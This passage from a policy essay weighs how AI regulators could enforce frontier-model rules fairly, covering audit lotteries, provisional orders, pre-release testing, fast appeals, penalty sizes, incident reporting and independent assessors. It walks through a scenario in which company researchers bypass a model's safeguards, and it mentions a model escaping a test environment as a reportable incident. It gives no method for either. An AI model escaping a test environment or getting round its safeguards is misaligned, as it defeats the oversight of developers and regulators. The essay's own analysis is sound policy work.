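Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose which towns' spending to audit, so a mayor could not easily claim that the president's party had chosen the town. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent.

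People who want regulators to focus on the greatest danger will dislike a lottery that could send the only expert team to the least capable developer first. The regulator could give more capable developers more tickets, though the others could then expect to wait longer. It would also need to depart from the lottery order in an emergency, and it could limit abuse by publishing each departure and the reason for it.

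### Deciding while the model is still on sale

In the same example, the original penalty deters a developer only if it arrives within about nine months. A penalty that took four and a half years, as in the Meta privacy case, would come too late to deter the developer.

One solution is to issue a temporary order while the case continues. In June 2019 the European Commission opened an antitrust case against the chipmaker Broadcom, and in October it ordered the company to stop applying certain contract terms until the case ended. The Commission had not used this power for 18 years. It had to show that Broadcom had probably broken the law and that waiting risked serious and irreparable damage to competition. An AI regulator could use a similar test based on danger to the public. The order should expire unless the regulator renews it, so that it does not put one developer at a lasting disadvantage.

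Another solution is to make the decision before release. The Schatz-Warner bill would give the new board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release. Warner's July bill would have given the National Security Agency the model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). If every developer waits equally long, their relative positions stay the same. But if Birch's review takes 45 days and Alder's takes 75, the review sets Alder back a month relative to Birch.

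A firm limit would prevent this by letting a developer release its model on day 45 unless the board had objected in writing. But officials might allow the release of models they had not finished testing. Drug regulation gives some grounds for concern. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that medicines approved just before the US Food and Drug Administration's deadlines later had more safety problems than others. Difficult cases may take longer to review, which could explain part of the difference.

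Giving the government access to models before release also gives it less power than requiring its approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models. Companies lose more from uneven enforcement when officials have a stronger power to block their models.

### Written reasons, quick review and separation from purchasing

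In August 2026, Senator Warner and four other senators asked the administration to explain its oversight of new models and its standards for judging a security risk (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require an emergency order to include much of this information. The order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and any correction by the developer that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to give the facts and main reasons in writing for a final order, but would need only a preliminary basis for a provisional one.

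A regulator's reasons are more useful if an independent body can reject them quickly. US aviation law offers a model. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. Fast review would matter to an AI developer because it could keep most of its customers through a five-day suspension but might lose them during five months of litigation.

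Cruz objected that the Schatz-Warner bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". The Center for American Progress reaches a similar position from the political left. It accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It wants these safeguards to apply whatever legal power the government uses, so that officials can't avoid them by returning to export controls, which are largely exempt from ordinary court review. However, a company with enough support in Congress might use an override to escape a justified order.

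National security agencies will object that written reasons can reveal a weakness to attackers. The government could publish a short summary and show the rest to the reviewer and to the developer's lawyers who hold security clearances.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would accept a system that requires approval before release. It concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law, but that claims based on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, would be a negligible obstacle. The law should still define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The paper's greater concern is that ordinary agency procedure is too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act would use that procedure and allow 180 days for its main regulations, so a testing method could be out of date by the time it took effect.

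Another safeguard would be to separate government purchasing from enforcement. After the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, nobody outside government could be sure that the export order was unrelated. The law could bar anyone who negotiates contracts with a developer from helping decide whether to issue an order against it, and require a record of every contact between the negotiators and those who decide on orders. The military would still need a way to pass on evidence, since its agencies may know the most about cyberattacks.

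The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but need not follow the advice. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary. A president who wanted to punish a company would therefore have to persuade only one official.

Court review does little about the opposite problem, an official who protects a friend, because the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A second enforcer can help, and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue over breaches of its reporting and assessment duties. But if the US Attorney General sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same breach while that case lasted, so a weak federal lawsuit could protect the developer from state suits for years.

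Uneven enforcement is one reason to care about the dispute over state AI laws. Cruz wants federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, and the Senate draft that Stan reported on would have overridden state AI laws. ARI and its allies want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. One national rule is easier to follow, and separate state enforcers may treat the same conduct differently. But a single national enforcer can also choose not to act against a company, which would spare it in every state.

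### Penalties that exceed the gain

Choosing enforcement targets fairly does not deter companies if they still expect to gain from breaking the rule. To deter them, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being penalised.

Suppose Alder, with a turnover of $20 billion, launches a model 90 days before finishing a required evaluation and gains $200 million. The table treats this as one violation lasting 90 days. The $250,000-a-day figure for the Schatz-Warner bill comes from *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

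| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Chance of a maximum penalty needed to deter Alder |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $22.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act | $90 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | Above 33 percent |

Daily fines grow with the length of the violation, but the American amounts are too small to deter a company of Alder's size. Scaling the penalty to the company's gain from the violation would fix that. If Alder had a one-in-four chance of being penalised, the penalty would have to be more than $800 million to deter it, which exceeds even the European limit.

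The gain is hard to measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a computer model, BEN, that estimates what a polluter saved by delaying or avoiding the cost of compliance. But Alder may have saved only $2 million by postponing its evaluation, with most of its gain coming from customers who would otherwise have chosen Birch. A regulator would have to estimate how many such customers there were, and Alder's economists would dispute its assumptions. Large fines also invite court challenges, such as the one that overturned Amazon's fine in Luxembourg.

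The regulator could offset the time a developer gained by delaying its next release. Holding up Alder's next model for 90 days would give Birch the chance it had lost and avoid a dispute about revenue. The delay would also hurt customers, who would wait longer for a model that might be better or safer than the old one.

### Making candour less costly

A developer that reports its own incidents can draw more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. American aviation protects pilots who report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually impose no penalty for it, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

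The bills in Congress rely more on penalties for failing to report. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a House bill that would require designated developers to report incidents within seven days or pay up to $2 million per violation per day. The public would not see the reports, but the Secretary of Commerce could use them to enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours. These penalties matter only if someone discovers a hidden incident, so a published penalty discount for early reporting would be a useful addition.

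When one developer reports a safety problem, the regulator could also ask its rivals whether they have had the same problem. If Alder reports that its model escaped from a test environment, the regulator would ask Birch within a week whether the same has happened there, and would penalise a false answer heavily. Alder's honesty would then no longer make it the only company under scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for risks inside companies by requiring every large developer to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

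Developers will object that the regulator could reveal their trade secrets if it uses their accident reports to question rivals. The regulator can usually remove the name and technical details, but there are so few frontier developers that the one being questioned may still guess whose accident it was.

### Checking what developers claim

Most of these rules fail if the regulator cannot check what developers report. The November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls for the ability to verify, in particular, how much computing power developers use and what their evaluations found. The signatories say full enforcement would benefit European companies. It would also let the AI Office compare a candid developer with one that reports only favourable results.

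The FRONTIER Act would assign much of this work to licensed private organisations. They would have access to a very large developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. They could lose their licence if models they had approved proved unsafe, but nobody could sue them over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

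The developer would choose its own assessor from the licensed organisations, which is a serious weakness. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a better arrangement in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

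Random assignment of assessors could have a smaller effect in AI, because a judgement about a model's safety is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading. It would still stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. It would need several qualified organisations, each with good security, because developers will reasonably fear leaks. To allow for a shortage of assessors, the bill would not require developers to hire one until at least a year after the department licenses the first that has room for a client. Congress's audit office would report on the market every year.

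### The June 2026 order under these rules

Suppose that before June 2026 Congress had passed a law that required 45 days of access before release, allowed provisional orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, copied the aviation timetable for appeals, and required a comparator test within 72 hours of an order.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Anthropic gives the government access to both models | Safety board begins testing |
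| 11 June, evening | Amazon reports its bypass of Fable 5 | Technical staff on duty score its severity |
| 12 June, evening | Provisional order, with a reason and conditions for lifting it | Secretary of Commerce |
| 14 June, evening | Last chance for Anthropic to request an emergency review | Anthropic |
| 15 June, evening | Results of the same prompts on rival models | Government testers |
| 19 June, at the latest | Ruling on whether there is an emergency | Independent reviewer |

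Under a safety regime, the government could still have acted on the same Friday. The two sides would then have argued about evidence, and if Anthropic had won, Fable 5 could have returned within about a week instead of 18 days. OpenAI would also have benefited, because officials would have had to decide by 15 June whether to compare what the models produced or what they could do without safeguards. OpenAI would then have known the standard 11 days before it launched GPT-5.6 under restrictions.

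The early access might have prevented the order, or at least moved the dispute to before the launch, when a delay would be less disruptive. But 45 days of testing might also have missed the bypass, and companies that use a model in their real work will keep finding problems that testers missed.

If the procedure left a danger in place, the most likely cause would be a wrong decision on 19 June. If the testers had confirmed Anthropic's results, the reviewer might well have lifted the order because weaker models could write the same code. If someone had then extended the bypass to reach the stronger abilities officials feared, Fable 5 could have been on sale for up to 12 days longer than it was, perhaps before Anthropic had finished its new classifier. The reviewer could instead have kept a narrower restriction, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. That would have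 let most customers return, but the restriction would have depended on classifiers to recognise those requests, and Amazon's researchers had just got round Fable 5's safeguards.

A comparator test would also have failed to address the government's real concern if that concern was the suspected access by a China-linked group. Officials would have had to give the reviewer evidence of that access in a closed hearing. If they had refused in order to protect a source, the order might have ended while the group still had access.

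The legal standard could have caused a longer gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds as California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). One working exploit might not meet that standard. A lower standard would let officials stop smaller dangers in a day, but it would also give them more occasions to choose whom to stop.
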